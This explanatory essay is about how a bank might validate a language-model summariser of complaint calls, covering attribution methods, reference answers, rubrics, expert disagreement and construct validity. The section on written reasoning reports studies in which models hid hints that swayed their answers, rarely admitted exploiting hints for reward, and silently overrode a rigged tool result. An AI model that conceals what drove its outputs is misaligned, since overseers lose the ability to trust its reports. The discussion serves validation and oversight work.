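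The literature review covers published work on the language model's abilities and weaknesses, and the developers' reasons for choosing it. For the summariser, it could reveal that the model is known to omit details from long conversations, and the validator would then test for this on the bank's own calls. The authors concede that the field changes quickly and that vendors share few details of development. Findings about last year's version of a model may also not apply to this year's.

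Their data review mostly covers data that the bank controls; they had already accepted that nobody could test the vendor's training data. The validator checks for personal information that could leak and for test calls that do not represent the whole population. If the calls have no useful labels, software can group them by meaning, and the validator can draw some from each group. Otherwise, a random sample of 500 could consist almost entirely of complaints about card fees. If the bank has trained the language model further on ideal summaries, the validator also checks the quality and consistency of those summaries.

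The review of specification concerns how the bank customised the language model. It covers the wording of the prompt, the settings for choosing tokens and how the developers carried out any further training. This part is most like an ordinary validation, because the bank made these choices and can defend them. The authors also want validators to check the limit on how much text the language model can take in. At 150 words a minute, an hour-long call contains about 9,000 words, or perhaps 12,000 tokens. Fitting in that much text was a serious constraint a few years ago, but leading language models now accept far more. Even when the whole call fits, the language model may not use every part of it equally well.

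The authors are least confident about the explainability review. A validator can try to trace each statement in a single summary to its source in the transcript. Explaining how the language model behaves in general is much harder, and the authors think it may need a new definition of explanation. They suggest profiling the model's behaviour on carefully chosen sets of tests, and say the area needs considerable research.

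For fairness, they again give up on the training data and say the "only practical solution" is to run other models that check the output for bias. Validators can use the same models to measure bias, or they can compare results between groups of customers. At the invented bank, a validator making that comparison might check whether the summariser omits more promises from calls by people with strong regional accents. A difference could come from the transcription software, so the validator would also have to compare the transcripts with the recordings.

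Benchmarking means comparing the model with an alternative, preferably a simpler one. The paper's example is extractive summarisation, which copies sentences from the source instead of writing new ones. Such a system could pick out sentences in which the agent says "refund" or "I'll send". It cannot invent a promise, but it may copy "I'll refund that" and miss the agent's correction a minute later. If it caught 94% of promises and the language model caught 95%, the bank would struggle to justify the more complex system. The bank can also compare its language model with a larger one to find what its own misses, although, according to the paper, the better system may cost too much to deploy.

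In practice, the fairness and benchmarking checks test the summariser's output, and so does much of what the paper suggests for explainability. Testing output is a reasonable way to learn about the summariser, but it leaves outcomes analysis to supply much of the evidence that would otherwise come from conceptual soundness. If the bank has few calls with known correct summaries, the evidence from both will be weak, and neither will make up for the other. Most of the justification comes from the specification review, which concerns what the bank added to the language model.

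### Judging the application

*Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, by Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), is the main proposal for repairing conceptual soundness, and it goes further by proposing that banks validate the application. It draws on their experience of validating generative systems for financial institutions at the consulting firm Prometeia. They divide validation into data, design, performance, governance and technical implementation. Under design, the validator asks whether the choice of language model, the prompt, the retrieval and any further training suit the purpose, and whether the developers have documented their assumptions and their dependence on outside companies. A smaller language model may be the better choice for a narrow task. It is a position paper, so it gives a sensible list of questions but little evidence that asking them leads to better systems at banks.

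The approach has support in SR 26-2, in which regulators ask banks that customise a vendor's product to document, justify and evaluate the adjustments. Nearly everything the bank contributed to the summariser is such an adjustment, and a validator can question each part.

The prompt limits summaries to 120 words. Staff may well read short summaries more carefully, but 120 words might not be enough for a call with five promises, so the developers should know how often such calls occur. The application also retrieves the terms of the customer's product, which could help the language model with unfamiliar names. But if the terms mention refunds within ten days, the summary may attribute that promise to the agent. A low temperature makes repeated summaries more alike, which is useful for staff, but it does not make them more accurate if the most probable wording is wrong. The filter that removes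 card numbers may also remove a complaint reference of the same length.

The bank also has to justify the permitted use. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's November framework suggests that a bank document what a system is and is not designed to do, who may use it, and when a person must review its output or suspend the system. The invented bank might allow staff to settle small complaints from a summary but require them to listen to the recording if the customer disputes what the agent said. It might also forbid the lending department from using the summaries in the scorecard. These limits are fairly easy to defend, and they reduce the harm from an error even if nobody knows its cause.

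This is an improvement, and a validator could do most of it without the vendor's help. But the justification of the prompt depends on the language model following it, which the bank cannot justify in the same way. The developers wrote "list any promises" because they wanted the summary to include promises, but that does not explain why the model should follow the instruction every time. In the scorecard, a coefficient of 0.7 raises the log-odds by exactly 0.7 whenever the characteristic applies. An instruction has no such fixed effect, and the bank can learn its effect only by running the application.

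The bank's knowledge can also go out of date when the vendor changes the language model. Payzun and colleagues therefore want banks to treat a new language model, prompt template or filter as a controlled change, and to retest it on accepted cases, known failures and high-risk situations. Retesting should catch the return of an old error, but it is less likely to catch a new kind, because the cases come from experience with the previous version. Payzun and colleagues also suggest replaying the same inputs with one component changed. If invented refunds disappear when the validator removes the product terms, retrieval is probably part of the cause. If they remain under every prompt, the validator has reason to suspect the language model but still doesn't know what is wrong with it.

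A bank that judges each application separately may also miss a weakness that they share. Suppose the summariser, a tool that drafts letters and a chatbot for staff all use the same language model, and an update makes it worse at handling negation. The summariser turns "we can't refund you" into a promise of a refund, and the letter-writing tool may then repeat it to the customer. Each application has its own documentation and a sensible prompt, so separate reviews might not find the fault. In SR 26-2, the regulators ask banks to consider the combined risk from models that rely on the same data or methods. The bank would therefore still have to examine the language model as a common component.

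### Two summarisers with the same results

The bank should care about a system's rationale even though so much depends on testing. Suppose two teams each build a summariser, and each system misses a promise in 9 of 500 test calls. The first team kept notes on its design choices. It told the language model to put promises first because early summaries often reached the word limit before covering them. It split calls longer than an hour into two parts because omissions became more common with length. The second team tried 200 prompts, kept the one that scored best and recorded nothing else.

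Part of the difference is statistical. Suppose all 200 prompts would miss a promise in 4% of calls over the long run. Each would then miss 20 out of 500 on average, but if their errors were independent, the luckiest would typically miss only about nine. In reality, many of the prompts would fail on the same difficult calls, so luck would probably play a smaller part. The bank can find out how much luck mattered by testing both systems on 500 new calls. Suppose each again misses nine.

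Then a customer makes a two-hour call, longer than any in the tests. The second team's validator can only guess what will happen, but the first team's validator knows that the software will split the call, and can predict that the summary may include a refund the agent promised in the first hour and withdrew in the second. The validator can test this prediction by writing ten such calls and checking the summaries. Here the rationale gives the bank a reason to expect worse performance than the tests showed, which is at least as useful as reassurance.

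The bank has to decide whether to use a system before it has seen all the calls, and the first team's notes help it decide. They contain the results of earlier trials and a reason to expect those results to apply elsewhere. The two systems could still turn out to be identical, down to the last word of the prompt and the rule for splitting calls. They would then be equally reliable, whatever the first team had written down, and the second team could use the notes too.

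A rationale can also be worthless, because developers may invent it after making a choice, and a language model can write ten plausible pages of reasons in a minute. The validator should therefore give credit only to reasons that a test could disprove. For example, if the first team is right about length, turning off the splitting should increase omissions in long calls. The validator can try this, and if omissions don't increase, the reason should be removed from the documentation.

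Even if the prediction holds, the team may not know why. The language model may miss more details as the text gets longer, in which case splitting should help with most long calls. Or long calls may tend to involve several accounts, and the language model mixes them up. Splitting might then help a little by accident, but a ten-minute call about four accounts would still go wrong. An experienced lender can often choose between two such explanations for the scorecard because they know how people get into debt. Nobody at the bank knows the language model that well, so the validator would also have to test short calls about several accounts.

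## Whether explanations of a model's behaviour can replace a theory

Even without a theory of the summariser, the bank may be able to explain particular summaries. Suppose one mentions a refund that nobody promised. A useful explanation has to identify what caused the error and help the validator make predictions about new calls. "The language model copied the refund from the product terms" could do both. If it is right, removing the terms should remove the refund, and similar errors should appear for other products whose terms mention refunds. "The language model misunderstood the customer" sounds just as reasonable, but the validator has no way to test it.

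### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. The two best-known methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP starts from an average output, adds the inputs one at a time and records how much each changes the result. Because the order can matter, it averages over all possible orders. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one input, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear equation to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original.

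If the scorecard's characteristics are independent, SHAP calculates each one's contribution as its coefficient times the difference between the borrower's value and the average value. Suppose 20% of applicants have used more than 90% of their available credit, and the coefficient is 0.7 as before. Heavy use adds 0.7 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.56 to a borrower's log-odds of default, compared with the average applicant. For everyone else, the same characteristic subtracts 0.14. The contributions add up to the difference between the borrower's log-odds and the average. They identify the cause of the score, but not necessarily the cause of a default, and the validator could have read most of this from the equation.

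Attributions are more useful when nobody can read the model directly, but they are also easier to misinterpret. For example, a fraud model might add 40 points when a payment is both foreign and made at night, and nothing otherwise. With a domestic daytime payment as the baseline, SHAP would attribute 20 of those points to each characteristic. A validator might then conclude that the same foreign payment made at noon would score 20 points lower, when it would actually score 40 points lower.

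With text, the first difficulty is deciding what to attribute. As Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out, neither the input nor the output of a generative model has a fixed structure. The language model does produce probabilities for the next token, so software can estimate how much each token in the transcript raised the probability of "refund" after "The agent promised a". But a 120-word summary has about 160 tokens and an hour-long call has about 12,000, so a single summary requires about 1.9 million attributions.

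Software could add these up into something shorter. The bigger problem is that the validator cares about what the summary says, not the probability of a token. If the language model becomes more likely to write "reimbursement", the probability of "refund" falls, though the meaning stays the same. The important choice may also have come several words earlier, when the model began a sentence about a promise. And if the summary omits the refund, there is no token to explain.

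A cruder method works better. The validator can remove one sentence from the transcript and run the summariser again several times. If the refund appears in 19 of 20 summaries with the agent's sentence "I'll put that forty dollars back", and in 1 of 20 without it, that sentence is very probably the cause. If the refund still appears in 12 of 20 without the sentence, something else contributes, perhaps the product terms or the customer's thanks a moment later. If the summary omits a promise, the validator can move the promise to the start of the call and see whether the summary then includes it. This is a controlled experiment, and it shares little with SHAP or LIME beyond the idea of changing the input.

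### Links to the source

The bank could also have the application link each statement in a summary to a passage in the transcript. An employee who reads "The agent promised a $40 refund" could click through to minute 14 and check the agent's words in a few seconds. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn that errors in generated text can be subtle, such as when the general trend is right but the financial figures are wrong. A reader who follows the link can find the correct figure in the transcript. Any statement without a linked passage is immediately suspect.

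The links are much less helpful for finding omissions. All four statements in a summary may have good links while the promised callback is missing. To find it, someone has to list the promises made in the call and look for each one in the summary. A link can also lead to a statement that the agent later took back. The words at minute 14 support the refund, but the agent may have withdrawn it at minute 31.

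Another problem for a validator is that a passage can support a summary without having influenced it. If software looks for a matching passage after the summary is finished, it will find the agent's words at minute 14 even if the language model actually took the refund from the product terms. The summary is then correct only because the agent's words happened to match the terms, and the next one may be wrong if the agent refuses a refund. If the language model writes the links itself, the validator needs to check them too, because they are also generated text. Removing the linked passage and rerunning the summariser would show whether the summary depended on it. Without that test, links are good evidence about a single summary but very weak evidence about how the model will summarise the next call.

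### The model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For the summariser, these might include a note that the agent offered a refund but first had to ask a supervisor, so the summary should call the refund unconfirmed. A validator would want this kind of explanation, but the model produces it one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing guarantees that it describes what determined the answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer.

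Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions and, when a hint changed a language model's answer, checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a validator should not take detail as a sign of accuracy. Training that rewarded correct answers made the language models slightly more likely to mention hints, then stopped helping. Where such training led them to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

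Young ran a similar test on 12 language models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each kind of hint, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the answer switched to the hinted one, and the reasoning included an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no strong relation to size. Across all models, the rate was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9% when it was presented as an expert's opinion, and 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer.

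DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8% in Young's test, almost double the earlier figure. The increase may be because Young's hints were more explicit, the vendor may have updated the model, and Young's grader accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The choice of grader alone can change the results substantially. When Young regraded the same 10,276 cases with keyword rules and a panel of three language models, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), one model ranked first by one method and seventh by the other.

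More mathematical measures of faithfulness also have problems. One measure in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) is how far the answer shifts when researchers remove the reasoning. The shift was smaller for a more faithful model, when it should have been larger. A vendor's claim that its model's reasoning is "90% faithful" therefore means little unless the bank knows how the vendor measured it.

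If the bank instead asked for a short explanation at the end of each summary, it would probably learn even less. With a rough keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers.

The reasoning is still worth reading. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention the cues that swayed them significantly more often than other language models. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), people can detect misbehaviour far better by reading the reasoning than by reading only actions and outputs. A validator has an excellent lead if the reasoning for an invented refund includes "the terms offer refunds within ten days", but learns very little if it never mentions the terms.

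A bank can adapt the hint test to measure how often the model's reasoning mentions what caused an output in its own application. It could take 200 calls in which nobody promised a refund and have the model summarise each one with and without product terms that mention refunds. Suppose that 30 summaries contain an invented refund only when the terms are present, and that the reasoning mentions the terms in 12 of those. The reasoning is then informative for this cause in 40% of cases. The test needs just 400 runs, but it covers only causes that somebody thought of in advance.

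Explanations may also become a worse substitute for a theory with newer language models. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* was fairly reassuring, because a model that cannot control its reasoning is less able to hide things in it. By November, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) were less optimistic in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*. They studied how well OpenAI's models solve problems without written reasoning and how well the models can control what their reasoning contains.

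They found that the first ability improves with lower perplexity and with some changes in architecture. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. It is the number e raised to the average penalty from next-word training, so a model that gave every correct token a probability of 60% would have a perplexity of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on model-generated data can increase the second ability. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies, but they expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models get more capable. A forum post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), collects further evidence for the link with perplexity.

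An update could therefore improve the bank's summaries while making the reasoning behind them less informative, so the validator would have to repeat the test with the product terms after each update.

### Tracing internal mechanisms

Researchers can also look inside the language model at its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They try to break these into features, which are patterns that correspond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 91. They can then draw an attribution graph, a map of how strongly each feature affected other features and the output.

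In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 completed a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". The researchers found that its activations already represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit", at the end of the first line, before it had written any of the second.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the case on Claude Opus 4.6 with a tool that describes activations in words. One language model turns an activation into a description, another turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards them when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. Descriptions of activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to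 "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to Opus's own activation. "Mouse" and "house" then became the most common endings.

This is much better evidence of a cause than written reasoning, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the output changed as they had predicted. But the change worked only about half the time, and it concerned one couplet.

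Another of their cases is closer to a bank's problems. Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem using a calculation tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and an attribution graph confirmed that this earlier result influenced its answer more than the tool's result did. A summariser might similarly replace an unusual fee in a transcript with the usual one. A validator who knew of the case could test for this by writing call transcripts with unusual amounts.

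The descriptions need checking because they often contain false claims. In one test on text about Korean history, a description named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that claims that recur at several points in a text are more reliable than those that appear once. They use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they then test by other means.

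A complete account would be much more useful to a validator, since it could describe how the language model behaves on any call. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain why such an account is hard to produce. A single neuron usually contributes to several unrelated features. Even if researchers separated the features perfectly, the features would still share a limited number of dimensions, so the network's weights also connect features that never occur together. A strong connection between "refund" and "volcano" could look important but do nothing in practice. Anthropic had earlier found that many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens.

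Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand language models fully. A complete account had proved difficult, and the team now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving easier, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The shift is partly a response to the decline of written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

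Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence of tangled neurons and can now understand most neurons even in very large models. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in an old image model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. If it holds up, complete accounts of models may be closer than they seem, but a validator would still need to know how millions of understandable neurons together produce a summary.

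Access is a more immediate obstacle for a bank. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led Anthropic to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. A bank could have noticed the Russian, but it would have lacked the activations and training data needed to find the cause. A bank that runs a downloaded language model is better placed because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained tools for several popular models, though it would still need staff who can use them.

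### What belongs in the validation report

A validator can put the scorecard's attributions straight into the report, because anyone can check them against the equation. For the summariser, the validator should report a cause only together with the experiment that tested it. For example, if the model's written reasoning mentions the product terms, that is only a lead on why it invents refunds. It becomes a finding if the validator removes the terms and invented refunds fall from 30 in 200 calls to 4. That finding counts equally whether the idea came from the written reasoning, a vendor's study of activations or a guess.

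Links to the transcript are mainly a control on use. They help staff catch unsupported statements, which is a reason to allow the summariser in more cases, but they don't explain why it works. Written reasoning should never count as evidence that some factor had no influence. A vendor's study of internal mechanisms deserves more weight if the vendor changed the mechanism and the output changed accordingly, and the study used the same version of the language model on similar work. Few banks will be able to get a study that meets all these conditions.

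None of this amounts to a theory of the summariser. The scorecard's equation applies to every borrower, including next year's, but explanations of a language model mostly begin with an output that somebody has already noticed. Suppose the validator investigates 20 errors and traces 12 to the product terms. The bank now has a useful rule about refunds, and can rewrite the prompt and test it on new calls. It still has eight errors without a known cause, and it can't tell from the explanations how many more errors are in the 50,000 summaries it produces each month.

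## Outcomes analysis when there is no single correct text

The bank can't count the errors in its summaries without something to compare them with. The scorecard's validator waits a year and counts defaults, but no later event will reveal the correct summary of a complaint call.

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC accept that outcomes analysis can take many forms, depending on the model's objectives, its methodology and the available data, which leaves some room for models whose output has no single correct version. They also note that when a model relies heavily on expert judgment, outcomes analysis helps to evaluate that judgment. With the summariser, experts instead have to supply the judgment that is used in place of an outcome.

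### What a back-test needs

A back-test needs four things:

- an outcome that occurs independently of the model
- an outcome that arrives soon enough for the bank to act on it
- an outcome that the bank can compare with the output
- an agreed measure of error

The scorecard has all four, though not perfectly. Whether a borrower defaults depends little on the score, although the bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have defaulted. The bank knows the outcome within a year, and everyone agrees that the gap between 200 expected defaults and 240 actual ones is the error.

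A validator can check the summariser sooner than the scorecard. The call is over before the summary exists, so the validator can compare the summary with the recording the same day. The recording is also independent of the summary, which can't change what the agent said. Later events depend on the summary because staff act on it. If it omits a promised refund, the bank doesn't pay one, and the payment records then match the incorrect summary.

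Comparison is much harder for a summary, because a 120-word summary should leave out nearly everything in an hour-long call. A validator can check whether each statement in the summary is true, but needs judgment to decide whether it leaves out the right things. There is also no agreed measure of error. Banks may disagree, for example, about whether omitting a callback is worse than getting two dates wrong.

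### Three summaries of one call

Suppose a customer calls for two reasons. Her card is blocked, and the bank has charged her a $35 late fee, her second this year, although she paid on time. The agent unblocks the card during the call and promises to call her about the fee by Friday. An experienced employee listens to the recording and writes a reference answer, a text for comparing other summaries with:

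- Reference: The customer disputes a $35 late fee because she paid on time. Her card was also blocked. The agent unblocked the card and promised to call her by Friday.
- Summary A: Caller wants a $35 late charge removed, saying payment arrived before the due date. Agent restored card access and will phone by Friday.
- Summary B: The customer says she paid on time and disputes a $35 late fee, her second this year. The agent promised to call her by Friday.
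- Summary C: The customer called because her card was blocked. The agent unblocked the card and promised to call her by Friday.

A and B are both acceptable. B leaves out the blocked card, but the card needs no further action, and B adds that this was the second fee. C reads just as well but omits the disputed fee, which was the reason for the complaint.

A simple score for word overlap is twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in both texts. The reference has 29 words. Summary A has 23, and 9 of them are also in the reference, so its score is 18/52, or 0.35. The bank might also use a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each. The rubric in this example gives 3 points for naming the disputed charge, 2 for the customer's reason, 3 for the promise and its deadline, and 2 for containing nothing false.

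| Summary | Words shared with the reference | Word overlap | Rubric (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 23 | 0.35 | 10 |
| B | 21 of 25 | 0.78 | 10 |
| C | 19 of 20 | 0.78 | 5 |

A summary scores higher on word overlap when it uses the same words as the employee. A loses credit for writing "charge" and "phone" where the reference has "fee" and "call". C does well because almost all the words it does include are in the reference, and "$35" counts for no more than "the". A second reference answer worded more like A would raise A's score, but it would not lower C's if the bank takes the higher of the two scores, as is common.

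A rubric measures only what its author thought to include. This one works because its author put the disputed charge first. C would score four out of five on a more general rubric, with one point each for fluency, length, tone, accuracy and completeness. It would probably score all five if the scorer had read only the summary.

### The oracle problem

Software testers have worried about this problem for decades. They call a means of judging whether a program's result is correct an "oracle". *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the problem as distinguishing correct from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. A program that sorts names has an easy oracle, since anyone can check the order. When there is no automatic oracle, a person has to judge the output.

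For language tasks, the usual oracle is a set of human answers. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) gives the example of classifying reviews as positive or negative and counting every disagreement with the human label as a failure. Terragni also warns that the labellers may disagree about what is correct. Testing is harder when a system may give a different acceptable answer each time. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), correctness is then often "distributional rather than point-valued", so a test has to accept legitimate variation and still catch real failures. Some testers avoid needing a correct answer by checking whether outputs for related inputs relate to each other as expected, as in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025).

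Testers have also learned to be somewhat wary of oracles. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes them as heuristics, which are useful but sometimes lead to the wrong decision. The reference answer above is an example, since it led to the same score for B and C.

The source of an oracle's authority also matters. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, points out that a check based on a written specification can look identical to one based on a language model's guess. If a language model wrote the bank's rubric, the validator should find out whether each criterion came from the complaints policy or from the model.

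### Substitutes for an outcome

The bank has five main substitutes, and each lacks something that a default has.

| Substitute | Independent of the summary? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | Yes, if the writer has not seen the summary | Other good summaries may score badly |
| Expert ratings | Partly, since the expert reads the summary | Experts disagree and can overlook omissions |
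| Later business results | No, because staff act on the summary | Many other things affect them |
| User edits | No | Staff correct only what they notice |
| Consistency checks | No | A repeated error looks correct |

Reference answers and expert ratings are slow to produce because somebody has to listen to each call. At 30 minutes a call, 500 calls take 250 hours. The bank can do this before launch, but probably not every week.

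Later business results cost less to collect and are closer to what the bank cares about. Suppose the share of complaints that customers reopen rises from 4% to 5% after launch. The summaries may have caused the rise, but so could a fee increase that month. A randomised trial would distinguish between these explanations. If staff settle 10,000 complaints from automatic summaries and 10,000 from notes written by employees, a difference between 5% and 4% is more than three standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The trial doesn't require anyone to define a correct summary. It would miss some errors, though, because a customer who forgets about a promised refund never reopens the complaint.

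User edits are poor evidence of how often the summariser fails. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend that people with subject expertise review outputs before the bank uses them for any decision. This is a sensible control, but it corrects only the errors that staff notice. Suppose 500 of the month's 50,000 summaries omit a promise, and staff notice an omission only when they replay the recording, which they do for one call in 20. They will correct about 25 summaries, so the omission rate estimated from edits would be 0.05%, when the true rate is 1%.

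The log will miss more omissions as staff come to trust the summariser. If they replay only one call in 50, they will correct about 10 summaries, and the log will show a 60% fall in omissions although the summariser hasn't changed. Many other edits reflect taste, such as changing "caller" to "customer", so a high edit rate may not show that the summaries are poor. If the bank later uses the edited summaries as reference answers, it will treat every omission that staff overlooked as correct.

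The bank can measure this over-trust. It could remove promises from 60 summaries of complaints it has already settled, mix them into reviewers' ordinary work and count how many the reviewers restore. If they catch 3 of the 60, or 5%, then 25 corrections suggest about 500 real omissions. That estimate is very rough, because with so small a sample the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 14%, which would mean 180 to 2,400 omissions. Real omissions may also be harder to spot than planted ones. A better check is to have someone listen to a random sample of calls and write down the promises before seeing the summaries.

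Consistency checks compare several outputs with one another, for example by running the summariser repeatedly on one call. They need no human answers, but agreement is weak evidence of truth. If the product terms lead the language model to invent a refund, every summary may mention it. Using several different language models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a working paper for the Federal Reserve, cites earlier work which found that language models' errors do not necessarily centre on the true value, so even the average of many answers can be wrong.

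### Whether a score measures the right thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things like personality, which nobody can observe directly. The quality of a summary can't be observed directly either. A bank can observe whether a borrower defaulted, but someone has to define a good summary before the bank can count how many a model produces.

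Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like the ones social scientists face when they study ideology or democracy. They separate four levels, which apply to the summariser as follows. The background concept is everything people might mean by a complete summary. The systematised concept is an explicit definition, such as "includes every disputed charge, every request and every promise the bank has not yet kept". The instruments are the rubric, the instructions to raters and the rule for combining their scores. The measurements are the resulting numbers, such as 91% complete.

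The separation is useful because people can argue about the definition without knowing anything about language models. For example, an employee who settles complaints may point out that the definition omits threats to go to a regulator. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go from a vague concept directly to an instrument, so nobody knows exactly what the resulting number measures.

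They also describe seven kinds of evidence about validity. For a score of completeness, a validator could look at them as follows:

- Face validity: the definition and the rubric look reasonable to people who handle complaints.
- Content validity: the rubric covers the important parts of completeness and nothing else.
- Convergent validity: the score agrees with other sound measures of completeness, such as a count of promises from the recordings.
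- Discriminant validity: the score does not simply follow something else, such as length or fluency.
- Hypothesis validity: the score confirms what the bank already knows, for instance that calls about several accounts are harder to summarise.
- Predictive validity: low scores predict a related event, such as a reopened complaint.
- Consequential validity: using the score does not cause harm, as it might if developers filled summaries with trivial promises to raise it.

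Convergent and discriminant validity are the easiest kinds of validity to test with numbers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, for mathematics, that scores on several tests of the same ability should correlate. Word overlap does badly on both kinds of validity here because it doesn't agree with the rubric and depends heavily on vocabulary.

Wallach and colleagues present no experiment showing that their framework leads to better evaluations, and a bank could fill in all seven headings without learning much. The predictive check is probably the most valuable of the seven, because it again gives the bank a real event to compare against, even if an imperfect one.

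Validators also need to judge the scores that vendors publish. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed the construct validity of benchmarks, the standard tests on which vendors compare language models. Twenty-nine experts examined 445 articles that introduced a benchmark, selected from 46,114 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 81.3% relied partly on exact matching with a correct answer, which does not work for summaries A and B. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it may not describe the ones a vendor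 is most likely to quote.

The reviewers had trouble agreeing too. Two of them independently assessed each of 46 articles, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Bean and colleagues recommend precisely defining the quality being tested, sampling test items properly and studying the errors. They give the example of an exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score is weak evidence of ability with harder numbers. A bank could make the same mistake by testing the summariser on calls from its staff training archive, where the sound is clear and the agents finish their sentences.

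### When experts disagree

Sometimes experts disagree because one of them made a mistake. If one missed the agent withdrawing a refund at minute 31 of a call, replaying that passage should settle the disagreement. In other cases, more than one rating is defensible, and replaying the call won't help.

Suppose ten experts must say whether summary B is complete, and seven say yes and three say no. The three may firmly believe that B is incomplete. Alternatively, four experts may firmly believe that it is complete, while the other six think either answer is defensible because the instructions do not cover problems that the agent solved during the call. If those six have to choose and split evenly, the result is also seven to three.

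*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proves that nobody can recover experts' full views from forced choices unless the experts are told what to do when several answers seem right. The paper proposes letting each expert mark every answer that could reasonably apply, which it calls a response set. Using response sets can change a decision. If the bank wants to reject any summary that at least half its experts could reasonably call incomplete, it should keep B in the first case and reject it in the second, where six of the ten would accept "no".

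They tested the consequences on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, with nine commercial language models as graders. Graders chosen for their agreement with people's forced choices performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In one toxicity task, the best-performing grader ranked second from last on agreement with forced choices.

The 31% is a worst case that depends on an assumption about how many people would also have accepted the other answer. The researchers had to simulate this because the existing data contained only people's forced choices. They varied it over the range they had estimated for the language models, which might not match the range for people. As a remedy, collecting both kinds of rating for just 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

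A bank should first try to remove the disagreement by improving its instructions, for example by stating that solved problems need not appear. If disagreement remains, the validator should report the spread of expert opinion, because an average of 70% complete would hide the difference between the two panels.

### Five reviews of the output

Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose five reviews for outcomes analysis, alongside their six for conceptual soundness.

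The performance review covers completeness, invented facts and fluency. The validator also tries to reproduce the developers' outputs, which requires a record of every setting, including those of the random-number generator. If the outputs cannot be reproduced exactly, the validator measures how much the meaning varies between runs.

To test robustness, the validator replaces words in the transcript with synonyms or adds misspellings, then checks whether the summary's meaning stays the same. To find weaknesses, the validator looks for groups of similar calls with poor results. For example, a summariser's output might be complete for 95% of all calls but only 70% of calls about joint accounts.

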